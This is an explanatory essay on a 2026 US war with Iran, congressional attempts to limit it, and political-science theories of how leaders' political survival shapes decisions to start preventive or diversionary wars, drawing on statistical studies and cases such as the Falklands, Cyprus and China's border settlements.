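CBS News' *House votes to rein in Trump on Iran* reports that the House vote of 3 June followed three failed attempts and that four Republicans joined the majority. The Senate agreed on 23 June, the first time both chambers had passed such a measure on Iran. The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) described the vote as a historic rebuke but noted that the resolution lacked the force of law.

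Senate support for the June resolution was also fragile. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats and their allies 47. Four Republicans voted for the resolution, but the Democrat John Fetterman consistently opposed such measures, so its supporters had only 50 votes. The two absent senators were therefore probably opponents. If they had voted against it, the vote would have been tied, and a tied resolution fails unless the vice president votes for it.

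Trump refused to comply (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*) and was bombing Iran again within weeks. On 23 July, the House told him once more to withdraw. The resolution also covered ground troops, and four Republicans again supported it (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*). The Senate rejected a separate proposal later that day.

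In September, Thom Tillis, who was not running for re-election, was the only Republican senator to join those already supporting an end to the war. The resolution failed by one vote with a Democrat absent, and DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, pointed out that Vice President Vance could have broken a tie against it. In November, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul were the only Republicans to vote for ending U.S. involvement. The breakdown in Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) shows that all 53 Republicans voted that day, so Tillis had returned to voting with his party.

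These shifts were surprisingly small given how unpopular the war was. But most Republican voters supported the war, and a Republican who opposed Trump risked losing a primary. Senators seem to have responded more to their own party's voters than to the country as a whole.

### The midterm elections

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Many prominent Republicans conceded that the war's unpopularity had cost them their majorities, according to a New York Times report cited in *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua itself called the war one contributing factor, partly because it had raised oil prices.

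This is weak evidence of how many seats the war cost. Politicians explaining a defeat may prefer to blame one man's decision. The president's party nearly always loses House seats at midterms, and the Republican majority was already narrow, so the party could easily have lost the House without the war. The war may have had more effect on the size of the defeat and on the Senate.

To find out whether the war affected votes, researchers could compare similar districts that differed in how hard fuel prices hit them or how many local soldiers went to the Gulf. This would be a better test than polls on voters' most important issue, because someone who named petrol prices may have been reacting to the war.

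The defeat did not change Republican votes in the Senate that month. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects Democrats to control both chambers comfortably when the new Congress takes office in January. But they will still be short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### What constrained the president?

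Very little constrained Trump before the attack. Goldsmith argues that presidents face only political constraints on the use of force. Anderson disagrees, saying that legal opinions and past practice make some operations easier to order than others. The war offers him some support, since Trump relied mainly on air power, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel treats more leniently than ground troops. But bombing also puts fewer American lives at risk, so Trump might have made the same choice without any legal constraints. International law had a more visible effect on Britain, which reportedly refused to let American forces use its bases for the initial attack because it thought the operation was probably unlawful, though the attack went ahead without them.

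An election only eight months away did not deter Trump either. The Constitution bars him from a third term, so Republican members of Congress faced the voters instead.

After the attack, the 60-day deadline forced Trump to give Congress an explanation. It may also have made the April ceasefire more attractive, though Iran's retaliation and the price of oil were sufficient reasons for it. Congressional votes embarrassed him but did not stop the bombing. The election may matter more in 2027, because it gave his opponents control over what Congress votes on and funds.

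Control over funding is the strongest tool that the war's opponents in Congress have. Passing a law to end the war over a veto takes 67 senators, but 41 can block a bill that provides extra money for it, because such a bill needs 60 votes. The White House asked for an additional $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for the Pentagon, according to Common Dreams. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributed about a third of the whole package to the costs of the Iran war. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills the president needs, as it did in 1973 to stop the bombing of Cambodia.

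Funding cuts work slowly, because the armed forces can keep fighting for some time with the money and weapons they already have. By late November, 23 Americans had died in the war, and Trump said it had funding through January, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). He was reportedly considering another round of extensive strikes and said he would "see what happens after January 1". Congress could limit a long war by refusing to fund it, but it could not have prevented the first strikes this way, because it had paid for the aircraft and bombs years earlier.

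## How does a leader's own survival change the case for war?

President Trump could not stand for election again when he attacked Iran, so an unpopular war threatened him less than it would have threatened a president seeking a second term. A leader's stake in a war can also differ from the country's because victory may bring the leader glory or votes and defeat may bring prison. Because of these private stakes, a leader may start a war that the country would be better off avoiding, or avoid one that the country would fight if it were a single rational actor.

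### Political bias

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models a country's decision as the choice of one pivotal person, who might be a king, a president or the median voter. Political bias is that person's share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country has at risk, so an unbiased leader has a bias of 1. A ruler who would take 20% of the spoils but owns 10% of the country's wealth has a bias of 2.

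In one example, two countries have wealth of 100 each and an equal chance of winning. A war destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, a country gains 20 from fighting (half of 40) and loses 30 (the 10 destroyed plus half of 40). An unbiased leader therefore prefers peace, while a leader with a bias above 1.5 wants to attack.

The other country may be able to buy the attacker off. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid this war, which is exactly enough to satisfy a rival with a bias of 3. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war. Two unbiased leaders can always find a peaceful settlement if they can commit to keeping it. Jackson and Morelli suggest this explains why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming checks and balances keep democratic leaders' interests close to their countries'.

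But in a preventive war, the rising state cannot make that commitment, so an unbiased leader may still attack. In the two-period example, the declining state expected 1.4 from a war now, minus a cost of 0.2, and at most 1 from peace. Suppose its leader weighs the costs of war k times as heavily as the gains. War is then worth 1.4 − 0.2k to the leader.

- If k is 1, the leader is unbiased, war is worth 1.2, and the leader attacks.
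- If k is 3, perhaps because heavy losses would end the leader's career, war is worth only 0.8. The rising state can keep the peace by offering 0.8 of the province's yield in the first period, and it does not have to promise anything about the second.

The leader switches from war to peace when k reaches 2. Fear of losing office can therefore solve the commitment problem by making the declining state's leader willing to accept a bad future.

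A leader who bears less than a full share of the costs of war is not always more likely to start a preventive war. If k is 0.5, the value of fighting now rises to 1.3. But this leader would also be more willing to fight in the second period, when war would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The rising state would have to offer 0.1 to avoid that war, so peace is worth up to 1.1. Fighting now is better by 0.2, as it was for the unbiased leader.

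The bias changes the decision when war is more costly. If war cost the country 0.5, an unbiased leader would value it at 0.9 and choose peace. A leader who felt only half of that cost would value it at 1.15. This leader's threat to fight later would still not be credible, because a second-period war would be worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. Peace would therefore still be worth at most 1, so the leader would attack. Political bias in favour of war matters most when war is too costly for the country but not for its leader.

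Voters may still have reasons to choose a biased leader. In the example with wealth of 100, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries can choose their leaders' biases and make binding deals, at least one country does best by choosing a hawk. But if nobody knows in advance how much a war will be worth, a hawk who extracts payments under the expected conditions may start a war if the possible gains turn out to be larger.

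Payments can also make war more likely when the recipient cannot commit to keeping the peace. In one example, a payment of 10 raises an aggressive country's chance of winning from a half to three-quarters, so it takes the money and attacks. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds, and the country stays at peace. A rising state trying to placate a nervous rival faces the same problem if it offers territory or weapons limits that make it easier for the rival to attack.

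Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, points out that in this model one country can pay the other, but the two rulers cannot swap territory or resources. If they could, both could take their disproportionate shares from a peaceful exchange and avoid the cost of a war. The model therefore works only if leaders have to fight to get their private gains. That is doubtful for money but more plausible for popularity or a place in history, which leaders are unlikely to get from a quiet exchange.

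### Selectorate theory

Political bias describes a leader's stakes, and selectorate theory explains them by the number of people the leader has to satisfy. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition may be millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few generals and party bosses.

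Leaders can keep their supporters loyal with private rewards, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend on private rewards and considers moving 30 of them to the war effort. Each member loses 3 in a coalition of 10 supporters, but only 0.003 in a coalition of 10,000. If victory is worth 5 to each member and the extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.2, each member gains 1 on average. This gain exceeds the loss only when the coalition has more than 30 members, so only the leader of the larger coalition makes the extra effort.

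Members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal after a defeat, because a supporter who helps a challenger to power may not get a place in the new coalition. If the challenger needs only 10 people out of a selectorate of a million, most of those who might help will end up with nothing. Changing sides is much safer if the challenger needs half the selectorate. An autocrat can therefore survive a failed policy by continuing to pay the members of the coalition, while a democratic leader has too many supporters to pay individually.

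Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) conclude in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* that democratic leaders put more resources into winning the wars they fight, which makes their countries unattractive targets. The paper also predicts that democratic leaders will start only wars they expect to win, because they are more likely than other leaders to lose their jobs after a defeat.

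Suppose that in the two-period example of preventive war, leaders value staying in office at 1, and a democratic leader always loses office after a defeat. War now is worth 1.2 to the country, but the 0.3 chance of defeat reduces its value to the leader to 0.9, so the leader keeps the peace. An autocrat who loses office after only one defeat in five values the same war at 1.2 − 0.06 = 1.14 and attacks. The democratic leader would attack if the chance of victory were above about 0.73, compared with about 0.64 for the autocrat.

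A democracy may therefore still attack a weak target. Schweller reached a similar conclusion from voters' attitudes, but selectorate theory requires only that leaders fear losing, even if voters have no moral objection to preventive war. Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 both fit the prediction, since American leaders expected to win without heavy losses. The later course of those wars does not count against it, because it depends only on what leaders expected.

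The argument about war effort treats victory as a public good, and Fearon notes that the results rely heavily on the assumption that the winning coalition cannot take the benefits of war for itself. If victory instead brought spoils worth 200 for the coalition to divide among its members, raising the chance of victory by 0.2 would be worth 40 to the coalition and cost it 30. Both amounts would be divided among the same number of people, so leaders of both small and large coalitions should make the effort.

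That objection is weaker for preventive wars than for wars of conquest, because protection from a stronger rival benefits nearly everyone in the country, though perhaps not equally. In Fearon's own model, an autocrat who loses a war loses everything, while citizens of a defeated democracy pay higher taxes to a new ruler. A small elite may therefore fear its country's decline more than ordinary citizens do.

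Leaders who make a greater effort in war do not necessarily start fewer wars. Tangerås (2008), in *Democracy, Autocracy and the Likelihood of International Conflict*, observes that selectorate theory gives no general result about how coalition size affects who starts wars. A leader who can mobilise the country more effectively is more likely to win, which makes attacking more tempting.

His own model does produce such a result. Its leaders suffer none of the direct losses of war, so they are too willing to fight, and the people who choose them can restrain them only by threatening to remove them. Voters can carry out that threat with almost no effort or personal risk, but members of an autocratic elite risk a great deal by moving against the ruler, so the ruler ignores the threat. Democratic leaders therefore need a stronger army than autocrats do before they attack, and they win more of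 the wars they start. But the model leaves out settlements and future shifts in power, so it cannot show how democratic leaders would respond to a decline in their country's power.

### A statistical dispute

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested selectorate theory on many outcomes, including public spending, health, corruption and peace. Their central claim was that the size of the winning coalition explains most of what scholars had attributed to democracy. This is hard to test because large coalitions and democracy usually go together. The book's measure of coalition size came from the standard data on democracy, took only five values, and had a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy.

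Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in how the book *The Logic of Political Survival* separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. An ordinary regression with both variables estimates the effect of coalition size from countries where it differs from what their level of democracy would predict. The book's analysis instead used as its control only the part of the democracy scores that coalition size could not predict. This credits coalition size with all the variation that the two variables share, so its estimate is exactly the same as if democracy had been left out.

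In the book's regression for government spending, for example, the coefficient on coalition size was 2.32, meaning governments with larger coalitions spent more, as the theory predicts. When Clarke and Stone used the actual democracy and income figures, the coefficient became −4.47.

They re-estimated 70 coefficients from the book's two main empirical chapters. Of these, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The estimates for war changed sign, and one of the reversed estimates was statistically significant. With a different measure of coalition size relative to the selectorate, they found ten significant results against the theory, two in favour and 17 that were not significant.

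Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion that coalition size has little effect. They ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy without the faulty step. Coalition size had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

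The reply makes it plausible that leaders with large coalitions govern differently. It gives much less support to the theory's claims about war, because a government can provide good schools and clean water without being careful about whom it attacks. But Clarke and Stone's criticism does not refute those claims, because their corrected estimates concern whether countries with large coalitions have more or less war, while the 1999 argument is mainly about which wars leaders start and how hard they try to win.

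### What happens to leaders after wars

All these arguments depend on what leaders can expect if a war goes well or badly. Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2007), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, give examples of leaders who lost office after a conflict and of one who kept it. Napoleon III lost power after Prussia defeated France, and Mexico's president Anastasio Bustamante fell after a dispute with France over unpaid debts in 1838–39. Margaret Thatcher won re-election after Britain's victory in the Falklands. Avoiding a war can be dangerous for a leader too, as it was for Neville Chamberlain, who had to resign after trying to appease Hitler.

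Researchers look for a general pattern by following leaders from the day they take office and estimating how wars change their risk of losing it. They count regular exits, such as election defeats, separately from forcible removals, such as coups. Their statistical models also account for unmeasured differences between countries that make some leaders more likely to lose office.

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that a leader's willingness to make concessions depends on how much the outcome of a dispute affects the leader's hold on office and how bad it is to lose office. They find that the outcome of a war has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in power, and that these leaders fare relatively well after leaving office. Leaders of non-democracies have more to fear on both counts.

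This seems to contradict selectorate theory, in which defeat is especially dangerous for democratic leaders. Tangerås also reads earlier studies as showing that democratic leaders face a greater risk of replacement after a conflict. But these findings can both be true, because democratic leaders often lose office whatever happens. Suppose a democratic leader has a 40% chance of losing office after a victory and a 50% chance after a defeat, while a dictator's chances are 5% and 35%. The democratic leader is more likely to lose office after a defeat, but being defeated rather than winning raises the dictator's risk by 30 percentage points and the democratic leader's by only 10.

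A leader's fate after losing office also matters. A defeated president can usually retire safely, while a fallen dictator may face exile, prison or death. Baliga and colleagues note that German leaders in the First World War believed a peace agreement would end their hold on power. They were right. Kaiser Wilhelm went into permanent exile in the Netherlands, and General Ludendorff fled to Sweden. Leaders in that position may prefer to continue a losing war, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection.

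The fear of losing office can also make preventive war more attractive. The earlier calculation assumed that only a military defeat endangers the leader, but a declining state that keeps the peace has to give up the province in the second period, and its leader may lose office over that too. Take the more expensive war, which costs the country 0.5, so that war is worth 0.9 to the country and peace is worth 1. Suppose that a democratic leader who loses the war or gives up the province has a 20% chance of losing office, which would be as bad for the leader as a loss of 0.5. For a dictator, the chance is 50% and the loss is 2.

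| | Value of war now | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 0.9 | 1 |
| Democratic leader | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Dictator | 0.6 | 0 |

The democratic leader keeps the peace, but the dictator attacks despite the danger because peace makes surrender certain, while war offers a 70% chance of avoiding it. Fear of losing office makes war more likely in this example, whereas it prevented war when only defeat was dangerous. A leader's insecurity can therefore encourage or discourage preventive war, depending on whether rivals or voters would punish a lost war more severely than a peaceful loss of power.

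Debs and Goemans report that their theory correctly predicts which types of non-democracy become involved in wars. That is encouraging, but involvement includes being attacked, and a leader who refuses concessions may end up in a war that someone else starts.

Records of what happened to leaders after wars may also understate the risks they faced. If democratic leaders start only wars they are likely to win, there will be few defeats to study, and leaders who expected the harshest punishment may never have fought. Punishment can also come slowly. Olmert stayed in office for more than two years after the war against Hezbollah that ruined his popularity.

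### Predictions for preventive war

According to selectorate theory, a declining democracy should attack early or not at all, because its leader wants very good odds and the odds are best before the rival has grown much. In the earlier example, the democratic leader would attack with a 0.8 chance of victory but not with a 0.7 chance, while the autocrat would still fight at 0.7. A rising state would then have most to fear from democracies while it was still weak. Whether a democratic leader would attack early also depends on how far ahead that leader looks.

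According to Debs and Goemans, a declining state is most dangerous when its leader could not survive a peaceful retreat. Such a leader might choose war even with poor odds of winning, so autocrats should be more common among leaders who attack strong opponents. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits this pattern, though Japan's military leaders had several other reasons for war.

Fearon gives a reason why citizens, not just leaders, might support a war of this kind. A democracy next to an autocracy has to pay for an army to deter it, because the autocrat cannot credibly promise not to attack. Defeating the autocracy and turning it into a democracy would end that expense. Suppose deterrence costs citizens 5% of their income every year, and a war would permanently destroy 2% of it. Winning leaves them with 98% of their income instead of 95%. Losing leaves them with about 69%, if the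 autocrat then taxes them at 30%. With a 95% chance of victory, war leaves them with 96.5% on average, so they should fight. With an 80% chance, the average is 92.1%, and they should not. This motive resembles a preventive one, but the democracy is trying to escape a permanent burden and need not be in decline.

The difference between democratic and autocratic opponents does appear in the data. According to figures Tangerås cites, wars have been about 14 times as common between two non-democracies as between two democracies, with mixed pairs in between. Baliga and colleagues, who studied militarised disputes from 1816 to 2000, estimate that when a dictatorship becomes a democracy, its chance of a dispute falls by 90% with another democracy but by only 12% with a dictatorship. The coefficients in their main model, however, imply that the odds of a dispute fall by only a little over half with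 a democracy and hardly change with a dictatorship.

In one model, regimes differ in their readiness for war because their leaders need different kinds of support to survive. The typical voter wants to be peaceful towards a peaceful country and aggressive towards an aggressive one, and removes a leader who gets this wrong. As threats increase, democracies therefore become aggressive faster than other regimes. The leader of a partly democratic country has a stronger bias towards war, because a hawkish minority is enough to keep that leader in power. A dictator can survive with almost any kind of support and does not need to please the hawks.

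These results concern wars and disputes in general, and leaders may fare differently after preventive wars. Schweller argued that a leader who attacks early can never prove that the war prevented something worse. Attacking Iran did not save Netanyahu's coalition. If voters give leaders little credit for preventing a danger, democratic leaders may gain less from a successful preventive war than these models assume.

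## Do insecure leaders start wars to save themselves?

Insecure leaders usually do not start wars to save themselves. In the best-known statistical study of the question, leaders who were likely to lose office started fewer international crises than secure leaders did. But critics have suspected both Trump and Netanyahu of this motive over Iran. The suspicion has some logic, because a leader who is almost certain to lose office can gain from a war that is terrible for the country.

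### Diversion and gambling for resurrection

A diversionary war is a war or confrontation that a leader starts to distract people from trouble at home or to rally support. The confrontation itself is supposed to help, by giving people a foreigner to blame or making them feel they should stand together behind their leader, so the leader does not need to win. A noisy border dispute might rally people as much as a war would, without the casualties.

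A leader who gambles for resurrection needs to win the war to stay in office. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of keeping office in peacetime and a 30% chance of winning a war. Victory would give the leader a 90% chance of keeping office, and defeat would mean certain removal. War then raises the leader's chance of survival to 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. But if victory is worth 10 to the country and defeat is worth −20, the war's expected value to the country is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. The leader therefore has an incentive to start a war that everyone else should want to avoid.

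Gambling on war makes sense only for a leader whose chance of staying in office in peacetime is below 27%. The choice also depends on what happens to leaders after they lose office. Suppose keeping office is worth 1, a quiet retirement 0, and exile or death −1.

| Fate of a leader who loses office | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| Always a quiet retirement | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Exile or death after a defeat, otherwise retirement | 0.10 | −0.43 |
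| Always exile or death | −0.80 | −0.46 |

A president who can retire safely unless the country loses a war has a strong reason not to risk one. In this example, even a punishment a quarter as bad as exile would deter the leader. A dictator who expects to be killed whenever he loses power has little to lose from a defeat and gains from any chance of staying in office.

### What voters can see

The phrase "gambling for resurrection" is associated with Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), which examines how voters can control a leader who knows much more than they do about a foreign conflict. In the model, the leader may be more eager to fight than the voters are, or less. The voters cannot tell which, nor whether a decision to intervene was sensible when the leader made it. They see only the outcome of the conflict, so they have to use that to decide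 whether to keep the leader.

This rule discourages reckless leaders from starting wars, but it sometimes removes a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. It also gives leaders a reason to prolong a war that is going badly. Suppose that if the war ended now, the country would lose 5 and the leader would lose office. Fighting on offers a 20% chance of a victory worth 10 and an 80% chance of a defeat with a loss of 20, which averages −14. The country should stop, but the leader can stay in office only by continuing. Voters could promise to forgive leaders who end losing wars, but reckless leaders would then have less to fear from starting them.

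*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) showed that leaders may gamble even when everybody has the same information. Suppose a leader's supporters will stay loyal only if a war ends with their country holding at least half of a disputed territory. The enemy offers 40%. A risky offensive would leave the country with either 70% or 10%, with equal probability, which also averages 40%. The leader would certainly lose power after accepting the offer, but would have an even chance of keeping it after the offensive. Supporters might like to promise to keep a leader who settles, but nothing would hold them to that promise afterwards.

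Their example is Germany's decision early in 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. German leaders knew that this would probably bring the United States into the First World War, as it did, but they were desperate for a peace that would satisfy their supporters. The case is not entirely clear, because the navy promised that submarines would defeat Britain before American troops could make a difference. Leaders who believed this may have thought they were serving the country as well as themselves.

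Both examples involve leaders who were already at war. Starting a war to escape trouble at home is a bigger step, because a leader at peace may still recover politically without going to war.

### The statistical record

By the 1980s, many studies had looked for a correlation between unrest at home and conflict abroad, and most had found none. But historians kept finding wars that leaders seemed to have started for domestic reasons. In *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989), Levy argued that the statistical studies were flawed. Most of them covered only 1955 to 1960, an unusually peaceful period. They also could not distinguish a government that attacked because of unrest from one whose neighbour attacked to exploit the unrest, or from one whose war had caused the unrest.

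The studies also overlooked a condition that the sociologist Lewis Coser had attached to the theory. Coser argued that an outside conflict unites a group only if the group already has some cohesion and its members believe the threat concerns all of them. Otherwise the conflict divides them further. If moderate unrest tempts leaders to fight and severe unrest deters them, a study that combines the two may find no relationship. Levy tentatively concluded that the link was stronger than it appeared in the statistics.

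Researchers still disagree despite better data. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) cites research that found democracies more likely to enter wars early in the electoral term, when their leaders are safest in office, and other research that found American presidents more likely to use force in election years.

The most direct test is *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003), which uses data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Fear of losing office may affect whether a leader starts a crisis, but starting one may also affect whether the leader loses office. To separate the two effects, the paper first predicts each leader's risk of losing office from facts such as the leader's age and how long leaders of that country usually lasted, then checks whether leaders with a high predicted risk started more crises.

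Chiozza and Goemans found that insecure leaders started fewer crises than secure ones. A democratic leader with a low risk of losing office had a 2.8% chance of starting a crisis in a given year, compared with 0.9% for one with a high risk, and the ratio was similar for autocrats. After controlling for the risk of losing office, they found that democratic leaders were as likely as autocrats to start a crisis. This suggests that democracies start fewer crises because their leaders are less secure. They also found no sign that crises rally support for leaders, who became more likely to lose office as the risk of a crisis rose.

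Yet gambling on a conflict would often have helped a leader stay in office. A democratic leader's chance of losing office in a given year was about 17% in peacetime, 9% after a victory and 15% after a defeat. Defeat seems harmless in these figures partly because most crises are much smaller than wars. A leader can survive backing down in a border dispute more easily than losing an army, so the figures are a poor guide to the risks of a failed preventive war.

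The study is strong evidence against the idea that insecurity generally makes leaders aggressive, but weaker evidence about leaders who are close to falling. Its model assumes that the effect of insecurity always runs in the same direction, but in the earlier example only a leader whose chance of surviving in peacetime is below 27% has a reason to gamble. Few leaders are in that position at any time, so they could behave very differently from the rest without changing the overall result.

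Rivals' caution may also hide the effect. The political scientist Alastair Smith argued in 1996 that foreign governments know a vulnerable leader may welcome a fight, so they avoid giving that leader an excuse for one. If he is right, leaders who want a diversionary war will often lack an opportunity, so the data will show few such wars even though the temptation is real. His argument is hard to test because researchers would have to count disputes that never happened.

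Leaders also differ in how they feel about using force. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* argues that starting a conflict appeals only to leaders who are comfortable with military force, and that hawks and doves should differ most when they are politically secure. If so, security would allow hawks to start conflicts they already wanted.

In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, a dispute makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. This extra risk hurts a leader who would probably survive anyway but helps one who would probably fall, even if the dispute brings the country nothing on average. Using records of disputes from 178 countries between 1840 and 2014, they find that new democratic and autocratic leaders are about equally unlikely to get involved in disputes. Autocrats start more disputes the longer they stay in power, while democratic leaders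 become slightly less likely to take part in them.

That pattern supports the view that security makes autocrats more willing to fight. But Valenzuela Correa and Smith measure how long leaders have been in office, not how likely they are to lose it, and they do not test their prediction about gambling.

### Argentina, Turkey and China

Even if diversionary wars are rare, they should appear in the cases that fit the theory best. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, examined two such cases, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found "surprisingly little" support for the theory in either.

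Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands is the standard example. An unpopular military junta governed during an economic crisis, and crowds in Buenos Aires cheered when its troops landed on 2 April 1982. *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (Oakes 2006) defends a version of the diversionary account, in which governments turn to conflict abroad when they can neither calm unrest with reforms nor repress it.

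The timing is ambiguous evidence that the junta invaded to save itself. According to *The Year of the Malvinas*, on 15 December 1981 Admiral Jorge Anaya, a member of the junta, secretly ordered a plan to occupy the islands. The large protest in Buenos Aires three days before the landing therefore cannot explain why planning began, though the regime was already unpopular in December. Anaya wanted to take the islands "but not necessarily to keep them", which sounds more like an attempt to win a quick success or force negotiations than a desperate bet on winning a war with Britain.

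After Argentina's defeat in the Falklands, an official commission questioned the members of the junta under oath and in secret, and its chairman asked them directly whether they had gone to war to divert attention from problems at home. Argentina declassified the testimony in 2012. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino 2019) concludes that the testimony casts doubt on that explanation. It argues that Argentina's leaders saw their country declining in the region and took a large risk to recover territory they regarded as lost. The junta was a small group cut off from the civilian ministries and intelligence agencies that might have corrected its judgement.

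Schenoni and colleagues consider the testimony reliable because the commission compared the witnesses' accounts. But officers who had just lost a war had a strong reason to deny that they had started it to save themselves. The evidence weakens the diversionary account without disproving it. Decline also played a different role here than in a preventive war, because capturing the islands would not have stopped any rival from growing stronger.

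Turkey had an obvious external reason to invade Cyprus. Five days earlier, a coup backed by the military government in Athens had overthrown the island's president and raised the prospect of union with Greece. Turkey's coalition government was weak, but a strong government might well have invaded too.

China's record is a more serious problem for the theory, because insecurity there often led to compromise. In an earlier study, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949. China offered concessions in 17 of them, often when the Communist Party faced serious trouble at home. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959 and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, China settled borders with Burma, Nepal, Mongolia and others. It made another series of agreements after the protests of 1989.

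Fravel argues that a government fighting unrest needs its neighbours' help, since they can refuse shelter to rebels, recognise the existing border and expand trade. A foreign quarrel would make that help harder to get. But China still fought India in 1962, during the first of these periods of insecurity. Its concessions also mostly concerned remote frontier land. China has never offered a similar compromise over Taiwan, so its record on other borders is a poor guide to what an insecure Chinese government would do there.

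### Why oppositions resist popular wars

If a war can strengthen a leader, the leader's opponents have a reason to stop it. The usual view, based on work by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, is that opposition parties support wars they expect to succeed, to share the credit, and oppose wars they expect to fail. On this view, a foreign government can infer that a threat of war is probably serious if the opposition backs it.

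Levy and Mabe point out that this assumes the opposition cannot prevent the war. Suppose a party expects to lose 10 seats if it supports a successful war, 30 if it opposes the war but fails to stop it, and none if it blocks the war. It should resist if its chance of blocking the war is above two-thirds, even though it expects the war to be popular.

In 1798, Thomas Jefferson's Republicans opposed war with France because they feared that President Adams and his Federalists would use a popular war to suppress dissent. Adams had drafted a declaration of war but did not send it to Congress, because he expected to lose the vote. In 1812 the Republicans wanted war with Britain, and the Federalists opposed it partly because conquering Canada or Florida would add Republican voters. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, resisted war with Serbia in July 1914 because annexing more Slavs would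 weaken the Hungarians within Austria-Hungary. He gave way after Austria agreed to seek no new territory.

A party may also oppose a war that most voters favor if its own supporters dislike it. Its motives are therefore hard for outsiders to judge, and a foreign government that sees a divided parliament may wrongly conclude that the threat of war is a bluff.

An opposition has the best chance of blocking a war when a leader depends on coalition partners or on regions with their own power. It has much less chance against a president who can order an attack alone. Israel's main opposition leaders supported the attack on Iran in June 2025. That fits this reasoning, because they had little hope of stopping a popular operation. They also feared Iran, and Levy and Mabe expect partisan calculations to matter less as the foreign threat grows.

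Secrecy makes it even harder for the opposition to resist a war. In 1982 Israel's Labor Party gave qualified support to a limited operation 25 miles into Lebanon, while the government concealed its plan to go much further. An opposition party would face the same problem with a preventive attack, because the government controls most of the intelligence about how fast the enemy is growing stronger.

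### Insecurity and the preventive motive

In the two-period example of preventive war, a leader who was certain to leave office after the first period kept the peace even though the country would have fought. Now suppose the leader has a chance *s* of still being in office in the second period, and still counts only the time in office. With a 0.7 chance of victory and a cost of 0.2, war is worth 0.7 + 0.7*s* − 0.2 to the leader. Peace is worth at most 1, so the leader is sure to prefer war only if *s* is above about 0.71.

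But even a leader who would almost certainly lose office in peacetime prefers to attack if victory would bring a 90% chance of staying in office, because war is then worth 0.7 + 0.63 − 0.2 = 1.13. The prospect of being in office to enjoy the victory is enough to motivate that leader, even without any concern for the country's long-term decline.

An insecure leader could still find the preventive argument useful. Few people would support a war to save a politician's career, but many will support one against a growing threat. The leader can also choose when to make the argument, because it does not depend on anything the enemy has already done. A prediction about the enemy's future strength is also hard to disprove.

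The rival leader's insecurity also matters. PRI (2021) describes research by the political scientist Robert Schub on states that face heavily armed rivals. Deterring such a rival is expensive, which makes an early war more tempting. But if the rival changes leaders often, a more peaceful one may soon take over, which gives the state more reason to wait. Schub found that states were less likely to go to war with heavily armed rivals whose leaders changed frequently.

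Leaders can also sincerely fear both their country's decline and losing power at home. Levy suggests that leaders who face both problems may be especially willing to gamble on a war that could solve them. The historian Fritz Fischer saw this combination in Germany in 1914, where leaders feared Russia's growing strength and the rise of socialism at home. If Fischer is right, evidence that German leaders worried about their domestic position does not show that their fear of Russia was a pretext.

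## Which non-democratic regimes are most likely to start wars?

Dictators whom nobody can remove are the most likely to start military disputes. Autocracies in which a civilian elite can remove the leader start disputes about as rarely as democracies do, which fits the finding that insecure leaders start fewer crises than secure ones. But most of the evidence concerns threats and small clashes. The Soviet Union's restraint towards China in 1969 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 help show whether this pattern also applies to preventive attacks.

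### Four kinds of dictatorship

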